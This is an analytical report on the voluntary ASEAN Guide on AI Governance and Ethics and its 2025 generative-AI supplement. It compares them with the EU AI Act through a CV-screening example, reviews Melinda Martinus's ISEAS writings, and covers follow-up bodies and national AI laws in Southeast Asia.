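# Melinda Martinus and the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

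## What the ASEAN Guide asks for, and how it differs from the EU AI Act

Melinda Martinus is a Fellow at the ASEAN Studies Centre of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore. She writes mainly on climate governance, cities and ASEAN as an institution. Searches covering only part of her work have found no analysis of the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. Her colleague Kristina Fong wrote the institute's own study of the Guide, *From Paper to Practice* (2024).

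The Guide runs to more than eighty pages and advises organisations in Southeast Asia on how to build and use artificial intelligence responsibly. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it on 2 February 2024 at their fourth meeting, in Singapore, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. It is soft law, meaning guidance with no penalty for ignoring it.

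ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, had ten member states when the Guide was published and has had eleven since Timor-Leste joined in 2025. Its Charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus, which in practice means officials talk until no government objects. A binding AI law would therefore need the agreement of every government, including those with little capacity to enforce one, whereas a reluctant government loses almost nothing by agreeing to advice. The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, attributes the light-touch approach partly to the members' uneven digital readiness and institutional capacity. As might be expected of a business group, it also credits them with being pragmatic where others are fearful.

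ASEAN traces the Guide to action 2.7 of its Digital Masterplan 2025, a 2021 plan. The action covers regional guidance for AI governance and ethics. Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, writes that the 140-page Masterplan never mentions AI. The two claims contradict each other, and ASEAN's is more specific because it cites a numbered action.

Singapore strongly influenced the Guide. ASEAN adapted the risk questionnaire from one that Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission published in 2020, and three of the six organisations in the case studies are Singaporean: a health start-up, the Ministry of Education and the government's Smart Nation Group. The Guide also draws on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which are voluntary and predate the EU AI Act.

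### Scope and principles

The Guide is for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional AI" in commercial, non-military settings. Traditional AI mainly recommends, filters or predicts, while generative AI produces new text, images or sound. The Guide's wording on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, could be read as either including or excluding it. ASEAN left generative AI to a supplement published in January 2025. Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* that the supplement is also voluntary. However, the original Guide does touch on generative AI, since the Smart Nation Group's case study is about large language models.

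Most of the advice is for the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, whether its own staff or an outside developer built it. ASEAN starts from seven principles:

- Transparency and explainability: deployers tell people when an AI system is in use and what part it plays in a decision, and can explain its reasoning in terms those people understand.
- Fairness and equity: deployers test regularly for bias against particular groups and correct what they find.
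- Security and safety: deployers assess risks before launch, protect the system against attack, and make sure a person can step in or the system can shut itself down safely.
- Human-centricity: AI should benefit people, which rules out designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make, and calls for some thought about jobs.
- Privacy and data governance: organisations collect only the personal data they need, with consent or another legal basis, and follow national data protection law.
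- Accountability and integrity: the deployer answers for the system's decisions, and at minimum records and corrects errors.
- Robustness and reliability: the system copes with unexpected inputs and gives consistent results, and deployers test for this before launch.

Hardly anyone would object to these, so the exceptions are more informative. If a model is a black box, a deployer may explain the effects of its decisions instead of its workings, or show that it gives the same result under the same conditions. Firms may keep fraud detectors secret so that fraudsters cannot get around them, and ASEAN wants a balance between openness and trade secrets. Repeatability seems a weak substitute for explanation, because a biased system can repeat its bias perfectly.

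### The four parts of the framework

The principles feed into a framework with four parts: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders.

Internal governance means deciding who in the firm is responsible for AI. A company can adapt its existing risk committee or set up an ethics board with members from law, technology, philosophy and other fields. It should refer riskier projects to more senior people and train the staff involved. ASEAN accepts that a dedicated board may be too much for a small firm, which can focus on managing the risks instead. In the Smart Nation Group's example, government teams experiment freely with language-model products but need approval from a central workgroup before testing them on users outside the team, and again before full release.

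The part on human involvement comes closest to a procedure. A firm that follows it would do roughly this:

1. State what the system is for, before collecting any data, and check that purpose against the principles and the company's own values.
2. Work out who could suffer harm, inside and outside the firm, and what kind. The bar depends on the sector: a hospital's diagnostic aid reaches "severe" sooner than a shopping site's recommender.
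3. Estimate how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. Effects on lives and livelihoods count here, as do the number of people affected, their privacy, and whether they could reverse the harm or seek redress.
4. Use the two estimates to rate the system as minimal, medium or high risk.
5. Choose the human role. With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it.
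6. Record the assessment, keep it for audit, and repeat it as the system or its risks change.

The fourth step is inconsistent. The Guide plots severity and probability of harm on a two-by-two grid. Low severity with low probability is minimal risk. High risk covers high severity "and/or" high probability, which takes up the other three cells and leaves none for medium risk. Shortly afterwards, the Guide advises putting a human in the loop for systems with high severity *and* high probability, which is only one cell. So a system that could do severe but unlikely harm counts as high risk, but the Guide doesn't clearly call for a human decision-maker.

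The Guide also sets no numerical thresholds, and each firm defines harm for itself. The level of human control depends partly on what is feasible. The Guide gives high-speed trading and driverless vehicles as examples where a human in the loop would not work, though both could cause harm. Two careful companies could therefore assess the same product in good faith and choose different levels of control.

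The ASEAN Guide warns that when a firm puts a person in charge of reviewing an AI system's output, that person may get so used to the system being right that they approve its output out of habit and miss the occasional error. The reviewer therefore needs enough time, and enough understanding of what drives the output, to disagree with it. It also matters whether an AI score is the only input to a decision or one of a dozen.

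Operations management covers five stages: defining the problem, collecting and processing data, building the model, analysing its outcomes, and deploying and monitoring it. The advice on data is the most concrete and covers six kinds of bias. One is proxy bias, where a firm removes a characteristic such as race but leaves in other data that correlate with it. Firms should avoid basing decisions on gender or ethnicity as far as is reasonable, but ASEAN encourages them to use the same characteristics to check results for unjust bias. This makes sense because a firm that deletes the information cannot tell whether its system treats groups differently. After launch, the deployer should monitor for drift, the gradual change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate. The ASEAN Guide also suggests ways to reduce energy use, such as keeping less data for less time.

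The last part, communication, starts with telling people they are dealing with AI. Deployers should offer a channel for complaints and corrections, and a way to request a review of a decision that has materially affected someone. Where a fully automated decision may have a significant impact, ASEAN thinks it reasonable for a human to review it. Deployers can also consider offering an opt-out, depending on the risk, whether the decision is reversible, and how much a parallel process would cost. A deployer that buys its system should use the contract to get information from the developer about the training data, the model and its safeguards.

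### What ASEAN recommends to governments

The national recommendations are mostly about promoting AI. ASEAN advises governments to train workers; support AI start-ups and open up public data; fund research; raise public awareness; and help businesses adopt tools that test AI systems. One such tool is AI Verify, a Singaporean toolkit with technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. None of the five recommendations is for an AI law or a regulator. In a bulletin for companies that July, ASEAN (2024) fairly described the Guide as "business-friendly".

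The Guide proposes that ASEAN set up a working group on AI governance, with representatives from each member state, to help put the Guide into practice. It also proposes that ASEAN adapt the Guide to generative AI and compile examples of organisations that have applied it. The working group's suggested tasks are to develop regional tools, support policies on talent and start-ups, bring researchers together, and recommend updates as the technology changes. None of these tasks involves inspecting companies or hearing complaints, though ASEAN presents the list as open-ended.

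### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a statute that entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act binds providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, as well as deployers, importers and distributors. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes the Act's reach as global, so a Singaporean vendor with customers in Germany has to comply.

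The EU AI Act differs from the Guide most in who sorts systems by risk. Under the Guide each firm sorts its own, whereas EU legislators did most of the sorting in advance, according to what a system is for. Article 5 bans some practices. A system counts as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The list covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas. Article 50 adds transparency duties, for instance for chatbots and synthetic media. Most other systems carry few duties.

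European companies still do some of their own assessment. A provider whose system falls under Annex III can conclude that it poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. But the provider must document that conclusion before selling the system and register it in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the reasoning. According to the European Union, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III category that can involve an independent assessor, so the vendor of a hiring tool, for example, checks its own compliance.

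National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the EU AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone oversees most systems that come from the same company as the general-purpose model they run on, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, examine records, order changes and impose fines. If a company resists an investigation, the EU allows daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

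Member states write their own penalty rules within the Act's ceilings. The ceiling for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of global turnover, a figure that Legiscope's *EU AI Act effective dates* also gives. Article 99(4) sets a lower ceiling of €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties. In both cases, the ceiling is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for smaller ones.

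The timetable has slipped. Duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before that. The European Union justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities themselves. On the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the current dates are these:

| Date | What applies |
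|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions and AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins for these, the prohibitions, AI literacy and general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including employment |
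| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

### One employer under both texts

Suppose a retailer receives 5,000 applications for 50 jobs. It buys an AI tool that scores CVs, and its recruiters read only the top 500.

If the retailer is in Jakarta, the Guide applies as advice. ASEAN uses résumé screening as an example of a fairness risk and notes that algorithms have discriminated against women who applied for jobs, so the retailer would struggle to argue that its tool is harmless. A wrongful rejection can deprive someone of a livelihood, and an applicant who never learns the reason can't contest it. That points to high severity, and so to a human in the loop. But the tool alone makes the decision for at least the 4,500 people whose applications no recruiter opens. To follow the Guide closely, the retailer would need recruiters to make the rejections too, with the score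 as one input.

The retailer would also ask the vendor what data the tool was trained on, compare scores across sexes and ethnic groups, and look for proxies for these traits, such as postcodes. It would tell applicants about the tool and give them a way to ask for a human review. It would then complete the Guide's risk questionnaire and keep it on file, because there is nowhere to send it. Only the retailer's own managers or ethics committee would check what it had done.

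If the retailer does none of this, it faces no consequences under the Guide. National law still applies, and the Guide lists Indonesia's 2022 law as an example of data protection rules. An applicant may have a claim under that law, but the claim would not depend on the Guide.

If the retailer were in Lyon, it could not rate the tool as medium risk under the EU AI Act. Employment is on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, and Euronews (2025) gives CV analysis as a typical example. The exemption for systems without significant risk would not apply, because Article 6 excludes tools that profile people, as a CV scorer does.

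The duties fall on two companies. The vendor must manage risks, train the tool on data that meet quality criteria, keep technical documentation, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. Under Article 26 the retailer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs, and inform both applicants and workers' representatives. The Act does not make a recruiter read every rejected CV, so on this one point the voluntary text, taken seriously, is the more demanding of the two. (EU data protection law separately restricts significant decisions that software makes alone.)

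A national authority supervises the retailer, even if the AI Office supervises the vendor because it built the tool on its own general-purpose model. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority. A retailer that ignores its duties risks an order to comply and a fine up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling.

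However, none of those high-risk duties applies before 2 December 2027. Until then, the Lyon retailer has to support its staff's AI literacy and obey general employment and data protection law, so its situation is closer to that of its counterpart in Jakarta than one might expect when comparing binding law with voluntary guidance.

Some tools will stay outside the high-risk rules after that date. The European Union exempts a system if the vendor put the first unit of that type and model on the market before the deadline and has not significantly changed its design since. Later copies of the same model are also exempt, so the retailer could buy a tool in 2028 that was first marketed in 2026 without taking on extra obligations. Vendors update software constantly, so the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant. For tools intended for public authorities, providers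 and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

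## What Martinus has published, and what it shows about her view of the Guide

Web and news searches for Martinus's name found nothing by her on the Guide, the EU AI Act or AI in general, but she publishes a lot, so the searches may have missed something. In April 2024, the contributor page *Melinda Martinus* on Fulcrum, ISEAS's commentary site, credited her with 40 articles on the site. By June 2026, Fulcrum credited her with 58.

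Each listing showed her five newest titles. The oldest in the 2024 listing is an article on COP28, the UN climate conference of December 2023, so the five cover the two months after ministers endorsed the Guide. They are about climate action, carbon border taxes, Indonesia's election, trade with Australia and a regional opinion survey. The five in the 2026 listing are about two ASEAN summits, a later edition of the same survey and ASEAN's climate governance.

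Martinus added 18 articles between the two counts, and the titles of about eight are known: the five in the 2026 listing, a review of the October 2024 summits, a commentary on ASEAN's image and an article on student mobility. The titles of the other ten or so are unknown, as are those of most of the articles she has published since June 2026. A title also may not show whether an article discusses AI, since an article on a summit could easily contain a paragraph on it.

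ISEAS also posted notices of two op-eds from early 2024 without giving their titles. Martinus and Zahra-Aridati (2024) published the first on 20 February, less than three weeks after the Guide's endorsement and six days after Indonesia voted. It is probably about the Indonesian election, since the same pair wrote the Fulcrum article on that subject. Asialink, an Australian centre, republished the second, a Fulcrum commentary by Lin, Martinus and Fong (2024), on 11 March. It is very likely the one on trade with Australia, which has the same three authors.

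Other people have written about AI for the institute. Fong studied the Guide itself, and Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide* argues that ASEAN also needs some binding measures. ISEAS's mid-2024 listing, *ASEAN Studies Centre*, includes an article by Gatra Priyandita on AI in the military and law enforcement. Indira Zahra Aridati, Martinus's frequent co-author, covered AI and climate change in *An Intelligent Trade-Off* (2025). The simplest explanation for Martinus's absence from this group is a division of labour. In 2024 she was the centre's lead researcher for socio-cultural affairs and Fong was lead researcher for economic affairs, and a guide for businesses fits Fong's role better.

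Her background is in cities. Before joining ISEAS, she was a programme manager at the Kota Kita Foundation in Indonesia and a researcher at a centre for metropolitan studies in Jakarta, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's profile *Melinda Martinus*. Salzburg Global's profile, also titled *Melinda Martinus*, lists smart city initiatives and digitalisation among her research interests. Her work on smart cities comes closest to the Guide's subject.

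### The ASEAN Smart Cities Network

Martinus (2025) wrote about the ASEAN Smart Cities Network in *Singapore's Role in City Diplomacy*, which she wrote for CIDOB, a research institute in Barcelona. Singapore launched the network in 2018, when it chaired ASEAN, to help cities in the region use digital technology and better infrastructure. The network began with 26 cities and now has 31.

Each city in the network writes a Smart City Action Plan, which sets out its priority projects in fields such as transport, energy or digital government. The city presents the plan at an annual meeting to ASEAN governments and dialogue partners, the outside countries with formal ties to ASEAN. Investors, technology companies and development agencies can talk to the city there and decide whether to take part. The network doesn't fund projects or regulate anyone, and each city keeps control over what it builds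 and how. Between meetings, the network runs workshops where city officials learn from experts and each other. South Korea, Australia, the United States and Japan have helped pay the network's running costs.

Martinus writes that this gives Singapore influence in ASEAN, new markets for its companies, and a way to spread its own style of city planning, which she describes as technocratic and centralised. She also accepts that Singapore wants joint responses to cross-border problems such as climate change. Singapore's foreign ministry set the strategic direction, and its Centre for Liveable Cities supplied much of the expertise.

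She praises the network mainly for its flexibility. Cities join voluntarily and cooperate through informal norms, without waiting for the consensus that ASEAN's decisions usually need. She argues that this lets ASEAN respond to problems of digital infrastructure, planning and climate resilience faster than its usual procedures would. The network also gives cities a formal place in an organisation of states, and lets them adapt ideas to local conditions instead of copying Western models. She calls it a prototype for a less centralised ASEAN.

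Most of her criticisms concern voluntary participation by cities with very different resources. Many lack the budget, technical staff or digital infrastructure to do much. Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta attract more attention from foreign partners and have more say over the agenda, so the network may reproduce the inequalities it was meant to reduce. Cities also don't always follow through on their projects.

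National governments limit the cities too. In Vietnam and Laos, cities answer directly to the state. Indonesia and the Philippines have given local governments more legal powers, but political fragmentation makes it hard for cities there to coordinate. Even after ASEAN endorses a project, the city often needs its central government's approval.

Martinus also doubts that Singapore's methods would work in many other cities in the region. Singapore plans its land centrally and has plenty of money, while those cities face land disputes, weakly enforced building codes and large informal settlements. Floods and public health problems in Jakarta, Manila and Ho Chi Minh City harm poor residents most. A smart city project that only makes services more efficient could widen the gap between rich and poor districts, so she wants smart city projects to address livelihoods and give residents a say. She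 leaves open whether Singapore's influence is transformative or mostly symbolic.

Her last concern is that, because outside governments help fund the network, cities get drawn into the rivalries between them. Her example is a plan for the Chinese company Huawei to supply surveillance cameras to Davao City and Metro Manila in the Philippines, which set off a dispute over privacy and cybersecurity. The example supports her broader point that cities face pressure from competing powers. It is weaker evidence about the network, because she doesn't show that the plan came through the network or depended on its donors.

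The paper sets out conditions for the network's success more than recommendations to anyone in particular. The network needs to give cities a lasting role, help the weaker ones catch up, and cope with foreign powers competing over infrastructure. Martinus also wants ASEAN to build the cities' projects into its wider policymaking, and expects the network to become a showcase otherwise.

These are reasonable conditions, but the paper is based on little data. Martinus doesn't report how many projects cities have finished, how much investment the meetings have brought in, or how long a project takes compared with one that goes through ASEAN's normal channels. Her claim about speed is also hard to reconcile with her claim that most projects still need a central government's approval. Perhaps finding partners through the network is quick and everything after that is slow, though she doesn't make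 that distinction.

The paper doesn't mention AI and shouldn't be read as a review of the Guide. Like the network, the Guide is voluntary and owes much to Singapore. But Martinus credits voluntary participation with making the network flexible and blames it for the uneven results, so one could use the paper to predict either that she would welcome the Guide or that she would find it too weak. The incentives also differ, since a city joins the network to attract money and partners, while a company that follows the Guide carries out checks at its own expense. A company with ample money and staff may skip those checks because nobody will penalise it. Martinus's argument is about cities that lack capacity, so we can't infer from it how she would deal with a company that has no motive to comply.

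### The State of Southeast Asia survey

Martinus also co-edits the *State of Southeast Asia*, an annual ISEAS survey that began in 2019. It asks policy and opinion leaders in the region about ASEAN and the major powers, so it is a poll of elites and not of the public. She discussed the latest edition with Aridati in Fulcrum's *ASEAN in 2026*. These are the main results they report about ASEAN:

| Respondents' view | 2026 | 2025, where given |
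|---|---|---|
| ASEAN leads in championing global free trade | 25.5% | 23.8% |
| ASEAN is the most trusted to uphold a rules-based order | 23.4% | |
| ASEAN is the region's most influential economic power | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| ASEAN is its most influential political and strategic power | 15.3% | |
| ASEAN's growing economic influence is welcome | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| ASEAN's growing political and strategic influence is welcome | 68.1% | |
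| ASEAN is slow and ineffective | 34.7% | |
| ASEAN risks becoming an arena for major-power rivalry | 32.2% | |
| ASEAN has taken active steps to mediate between Cambodia and Thailand | 38.9% | |

Some of the authors' descriptions go further than the figures support. They write that a majority consider ASEAN slow and ineffective, and that a majority credit it with active mediation, but both figures are well under half. They call the fall in support for ASEAN's economic influence slight, though at six points it is the largest change from 2025 that they report. They also emphasize that ASEAN overtook the United States for the first time as the most trusted defender of a rules-based order. The lead is 1.1 points, and Fulcrum gives no sample size, so readers cannot tell from the article whether it is more than chance.

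Martinus and Aridati jointly argue that people value ASEAN more as a buffer between the major powers than as an organisation that gets things done, and conclude that it is "indispensable, but increasingly insufficient". For this they blame its need for consensus, its yearly change of chair and its principle of not interfering in members' affairs. Their explanation is plausible, but the results they report are about how people see ASEAN and cannot establish why it is slow.

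They recommend, in fairly general terms, that ASEAN respond faster, hold together better, be clearer about its strategy and follow its meetings with action. They cite as good starts its mediation between Cambodia and Thailand and a task force it set up in 2025 to coordinate responses to American tariffs. They do not propose changing the consensus rule, although they name it as one of the constraints.

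Martinus and Aridati don't mention AI in this piece. The closest topic they mention is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a planned ASEAN deal on digital trade. They list progress in negotiating it among ASEAN's economic achievements of 2025, but don't discuss what it would require.

Martinus covered the two previous editions on her own. In 2024 she found mixed results, with ASEAN making progress in a difficult period, according to the summary on Fulcrum. Her article the next year had a gloomier headline, *ASEAN's Image Fades but Expectations Remain High* (Martinus, 2025).

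### The summit reviews

Martinus regularly reviews ASEAN's summits with colleagues. *47th ASEAN Summit* (Lin, Martinus and Fong, 2025) draws seven lessons from the October 2025 meeting in Kuala Lumpur, none of which mentions AI. The digital economy appears once, as one of the newer subjects in two upgraded trade agreements.

The review is mostly about diplomacy and trade. Its authors welcome Timor-Leste's admission but see it as a test of whether ASEAN can help a new member take a real part in decisions. They say traders make little use of RCEP, a large Asia-Pacific trade agreement, because some other deals open to them offer better terms. They note that members of the East Asia Summit, which brings ASEAN together with powers such as the United States and China, again failed to agree on a joint statement. They advise the Philippines, the next chair, to turn ASEAN's frameworks into action.

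Lin and colleagues don't say who wrote which part. The passages on trade agreements fall within Fong's field, so it would be risky to quote them as Martinus's own opinions. The same goes for *A Small Country's Big Moment in ASEAN Amid Challenges*, a review of the 2024 summits in Laos by Lin, Seah and two colleagues.

The 2026 review, *ASEAN's Collective Resilience Agenda* by Lin, Fong and Martinus, is blunter. It responds to the May summit in Cebu, where leaders promised to cooperate on energy, food, trade and maritime security during a crisis in the Middle East. It points out that ASEAN has never lacked mechanisms or declarations. During the Covid-19 pandemic, its members planned to buy vaccines together and to keep goods and people moving across borders, but many of these efforts fell short because coordination was weak and governments put their own countries first. Lin, Fong and Martinus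 see public support for trying again, or at least elite support, since 42.2% of respondents to the 2026 survey chose closer regional integration as the best response to protectionism and nationalism.

Martinus has made a similar complaint about the smoke haze that drifts across the region's borders from land and forest fires. A summary of her article, which appears alongside Fulcrum's *Between Ambition and Trust*, notes that ASEAN has policies against the haze and that it keeps coming back.

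## The gaps other analysts found, and what ASEAN has done about them

ISEAS published two analyses of the Guide in 2024. Fong's *From Paper to Practice*, a 25-page study, came out in June. Ngo Di Lan of the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam wrote the much shorter *Beyond the Guide* for Fulcrum. Both authors welcome the Guide but doubt that it will achieve much by itself.

### What Fong and Ngo argued

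Fong agrees with the US-ASEAN Business Council that light-touch guidance suits such an uneven region, and adds that ASEAN has no central legislature. When she wrote, Brunei and Laos had no AI governance policy, while Thailand was already trying to make some standards mandatory. She values the Guide mostly as a common starting point, because AI products cross borders and she wants the region to share at least some minimum safeguards. She also approves of the Guide's emphasis on human control.

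Fong questions whether companies can follow the advice. A firm that takes it seriously needs people to handle risk, compliance and testing. She cites research on data protection which found that the smallest firms spend more per employee on compliance than large firms do, though large firms spend more in total. A large firm can spread the cost of a tool over many employees and keep its own experts, while a small one may have to hire consultants. The Guide could therefore widen the gap between them. Fong accepts that doing nothing is expensive too. In one global survey, 16% of firms put the cost of their worst recent data breach at between $1 million and $9 million.

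The experts are also scarce. Fong quotes an estimate of a global shortage of four million cybersecurity workers in 2023, including 2.7 million in the Asia-Pacific region. The estimate is good evidence of a tight labour market, but it doesn't measure how many Southeast Asian firms would fail to find someone to review an AI system.

Finally, Fong worries that governments and businesses may not be ready at the same time. Singapore leads the region in an index of government readiness for AI. Yet in a 2023 survey by the technology company Cisco, only 48% of Singaporean organisations rated themselves fully or moderately prepared, against 71% in Indonesia. These are managers' opinions of their own organisations, and Singaporean managers may judge theirs more harshly. The survey also left out organisations with fewer than 500 employees, the ones Fong worries about most.

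She makes five recommendations:

- Governments should give victims a legal remedy after AI has harmed them. They could start by adding AI-generated content to copyright law, which is quicker than drafting a new statute. Fong admits that this depends on courts and regulators, which are much weaker in the region's poorer countries.
- Small firms should get help with the cost, such as temporary tax breaks or matching grants for training. Safeguards could also come in gradually, with the riskiest uses first. The Guide already asks firms to rate risks, so the new part is permission to leave the rest for later.
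- Governments should fund start-ups that detect deepfakes, and training in red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
- Policymakers should watch for psychological effects, such as weaker critical thinking and too much trust in chatbots that seem to empathise.
- The proposed ASEAN working group should have priorities and a timeline. It could also run regional sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision.

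Writing in Fulcrum, Ngo praises the Guide for matching human oversight to risk but wants ASEAN to go further. Ngo proposes that each member appoint an AI ambassador to the working group to promote AI governance at home and represent domestic concerns in the region. Members would also start talks on a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, above all for weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The agreement would cover algorithmic bias and the use of the most advanced models in critical decisions as well. Finally, Ngo proposes region-wide training, with AI ethics in school curricula and exchange programmes with ASEAN's partner countries.

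Ngo concedes that a treaty would be far harder to agree on than voluntary guidance. The article doesn't suggest how to persuade ten governments that decide by consensus to accept one, or what a government would gain by signing.

### Generative AI

Several of the harms Fong describes, such as deepfakes and chatbots that people trust too much, come from generative AI, which ASEAN covered in its January 2025 supplement, the Expanded Guide. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (2025), ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, confirmed that the digital ministers had approved the supplement and described it as deepening ASEAN's commitment.

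The Expanded Guide (ASEAN, 2025) addresses six risks that the original guide had named: mistakes that sound convincing, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias. It makes recommendations in nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, security and tracing where content came from.

The supplement differs from the original mainly in its audience. The original advises companies, while the supplement's recommendations are for policymakers at the ASEAN level and expressly leave out national governments. If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model and gives a customer false information, the bank, the model's developer and the cloud provider could each blame the others. ASEAN's answer is to hold forums where such companies, regulators and civil society groups work out who is responsible for what, perhaps in a voluntary framework.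 This may eventually help the bank but gives it no immediate guidance.

The discussion of the seven principles includes some direct advice for companies. They should protect their systems against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. They should also set measurable standards for acceptable output, since a generative system won't give the same answer every time.

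The recommendations on data are more specific to the region. ASEAN wants members to share datasets in local languages, because leading Western models have performed poorly in languages such as Thai and Vietnamese. It cites PhoGPT, a model that the company VinAI trained on more than 102 billion words of Vietnamese.

ASEAN also discusses frontier risks, which come from highly advanced models, such as systems escaping human control or helping people build weapons. It wrote in January 2025 that experts broadly agreed existing technology could not escape human control, and it listed frontier risks under "future consideration".

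The Expanded Guide therefore covers the missing subject matter but does not act on Fong's first recommendation. Copyright law and legal remedies are matters for national governments, and ASEAN chose not to advise them on either.

### A body to follow up

ASEAN officials set up the working group in March 2024, a month after ministers endorsed the Guide, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. Fong's study, published that June, still describes the group as a proposal. IMDA, the Singaporean agency that led work on the Guide, chairs the group. In January 2025 ministers expanded the group's role to include coordinating all of ASEAN's main AI initiatives.

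The group wrote the Expanded Guide and had met five times by September 2025. Ngo wanted it to monitor how members put the Guide into practice, and Fong wanted it to track their progress. IMDA lists the group's tasks as including frameworks, research, workshops and monitoring new technology, but not checking whether governments or companies follow the Guide. It doesn't mention AI ambassadors either. Fong's request for a timeline came closer to being met, since ministers also approved a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030.

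The group is close to the companies whose products it discusses. IMDA names Microsoft and Google as partners. The fourth meeting took place alongside a Microsoft seminar, and the fifth alongside a course for policy leaders organised with Google and a Singaporean university's public policy school. Governments with few experts probably learn a lot from these events, but the firms they learn from have an interest in light regulation.

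The second body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, has moved more slowly. In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on establishing it. The network is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. It is meant to strengthen cooperation on "capacity building, regulatory preparedness and safeguard measures", according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia*.

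CADE's headline, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, was premature because, as CADE itself explains, the leaders left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it. In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Six months later, in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, Kao (2026) was still promising that the network would be formally established by the end of the year. It is unclear whether ASEAN has kept to that schedule.

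### Binding force

The Guide has remained voluntary since 2024. Binding rules have come instead from one national parliament and a trade agreement.

Vietnam enacted an AI law in December 2025, the first in Southeast Asia. Fong describes it in Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, an article adapted from a paper she published in February 2026. The law was due to take effect in phases over four years, starting in March 2026. Like the EU AI Act, it sorts systems by risk, but it has fewer categories and focuses more on a system's impact than on its use. Vietnam also updated its intellectual property and cybersecurity laws at the same time to deal with AI, much as Fong had recommended in 2024.

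When Fong wrote, Vietnam had not yet settled the details of enforcement and planned to appoint regulators during 2026. How much the law requires of a company therefore depends heavily on rules the government had not yet written.

ASEAN members signed the trade agreement, called the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, in Manila on 14 November 2026, after talks that began in September 2023. According to Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, it is legally binding, covers AI along with payments, data flows and cybersecurity, and enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be in May 2027.

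Its AI provisions may be weak. Kao described them in July as "cooperation in emerging technologies", which sounds weaker than a duty to regulate. JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, predicted before the talks ended that large exemptions would weaken the binding parts. And because a trade agreement binds governments, even a strong AI chapter would apply to companies only through national law.

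Neither text addresses weapons in the way Ngo had in mind. A digital trade agreement is unlikely to regulate them, so a military code would need separate negotiations.

### Unequal capacity

Before the Guide came out, six of ASEAN's ten members had some kind of AI strategy, according to Fong's 2026 article. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a policy brief from ERIA, a regional economic research institute, gives the same count and attributes fragmentation in the region to this. Brunei is the clearest case of the Guide having the effect its authors hoped for. It has since published a national AI guide that cites ASEAN's as a key influence, and it has adopted a data protection order.

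The picture elsewhere is mixed. The table combines Fong's account of early 2026 with Trajano's country survey of September 2025:

| Members | Rules on AI | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law, in phases from March 2026 | Yes |
| Thailand | Draft AI law, no date for passage | Yes |
| Indonesia | Presidential regulation expected in early 2026, as a soft framework | Yes |
| Philippines | Rules for particular uses, such as elections | Yes |
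| Singapore, Malaysia, Brunei | Voluntary frameworks | Yes |
| Laos | National strategy still in preparation | Covers electronic data |
| Cambodia, Myanmar | National strategies still in preparation | No |
| Timor-Leste | Digital plan that does not mention AI | No |

The Guide tells companies to follow national data protection law, but the last column shows that three of the eleven member states have no such law. A rejected job applicant would have one to rely on in Jakarta but not in Phnom Penh.

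Timor-Leste has more urgent digital needs than an AI strategy. Only 34% of its people used the internet in 2023, compared with 58.5% in Myanmar, the next lowest figure in ASEAN.

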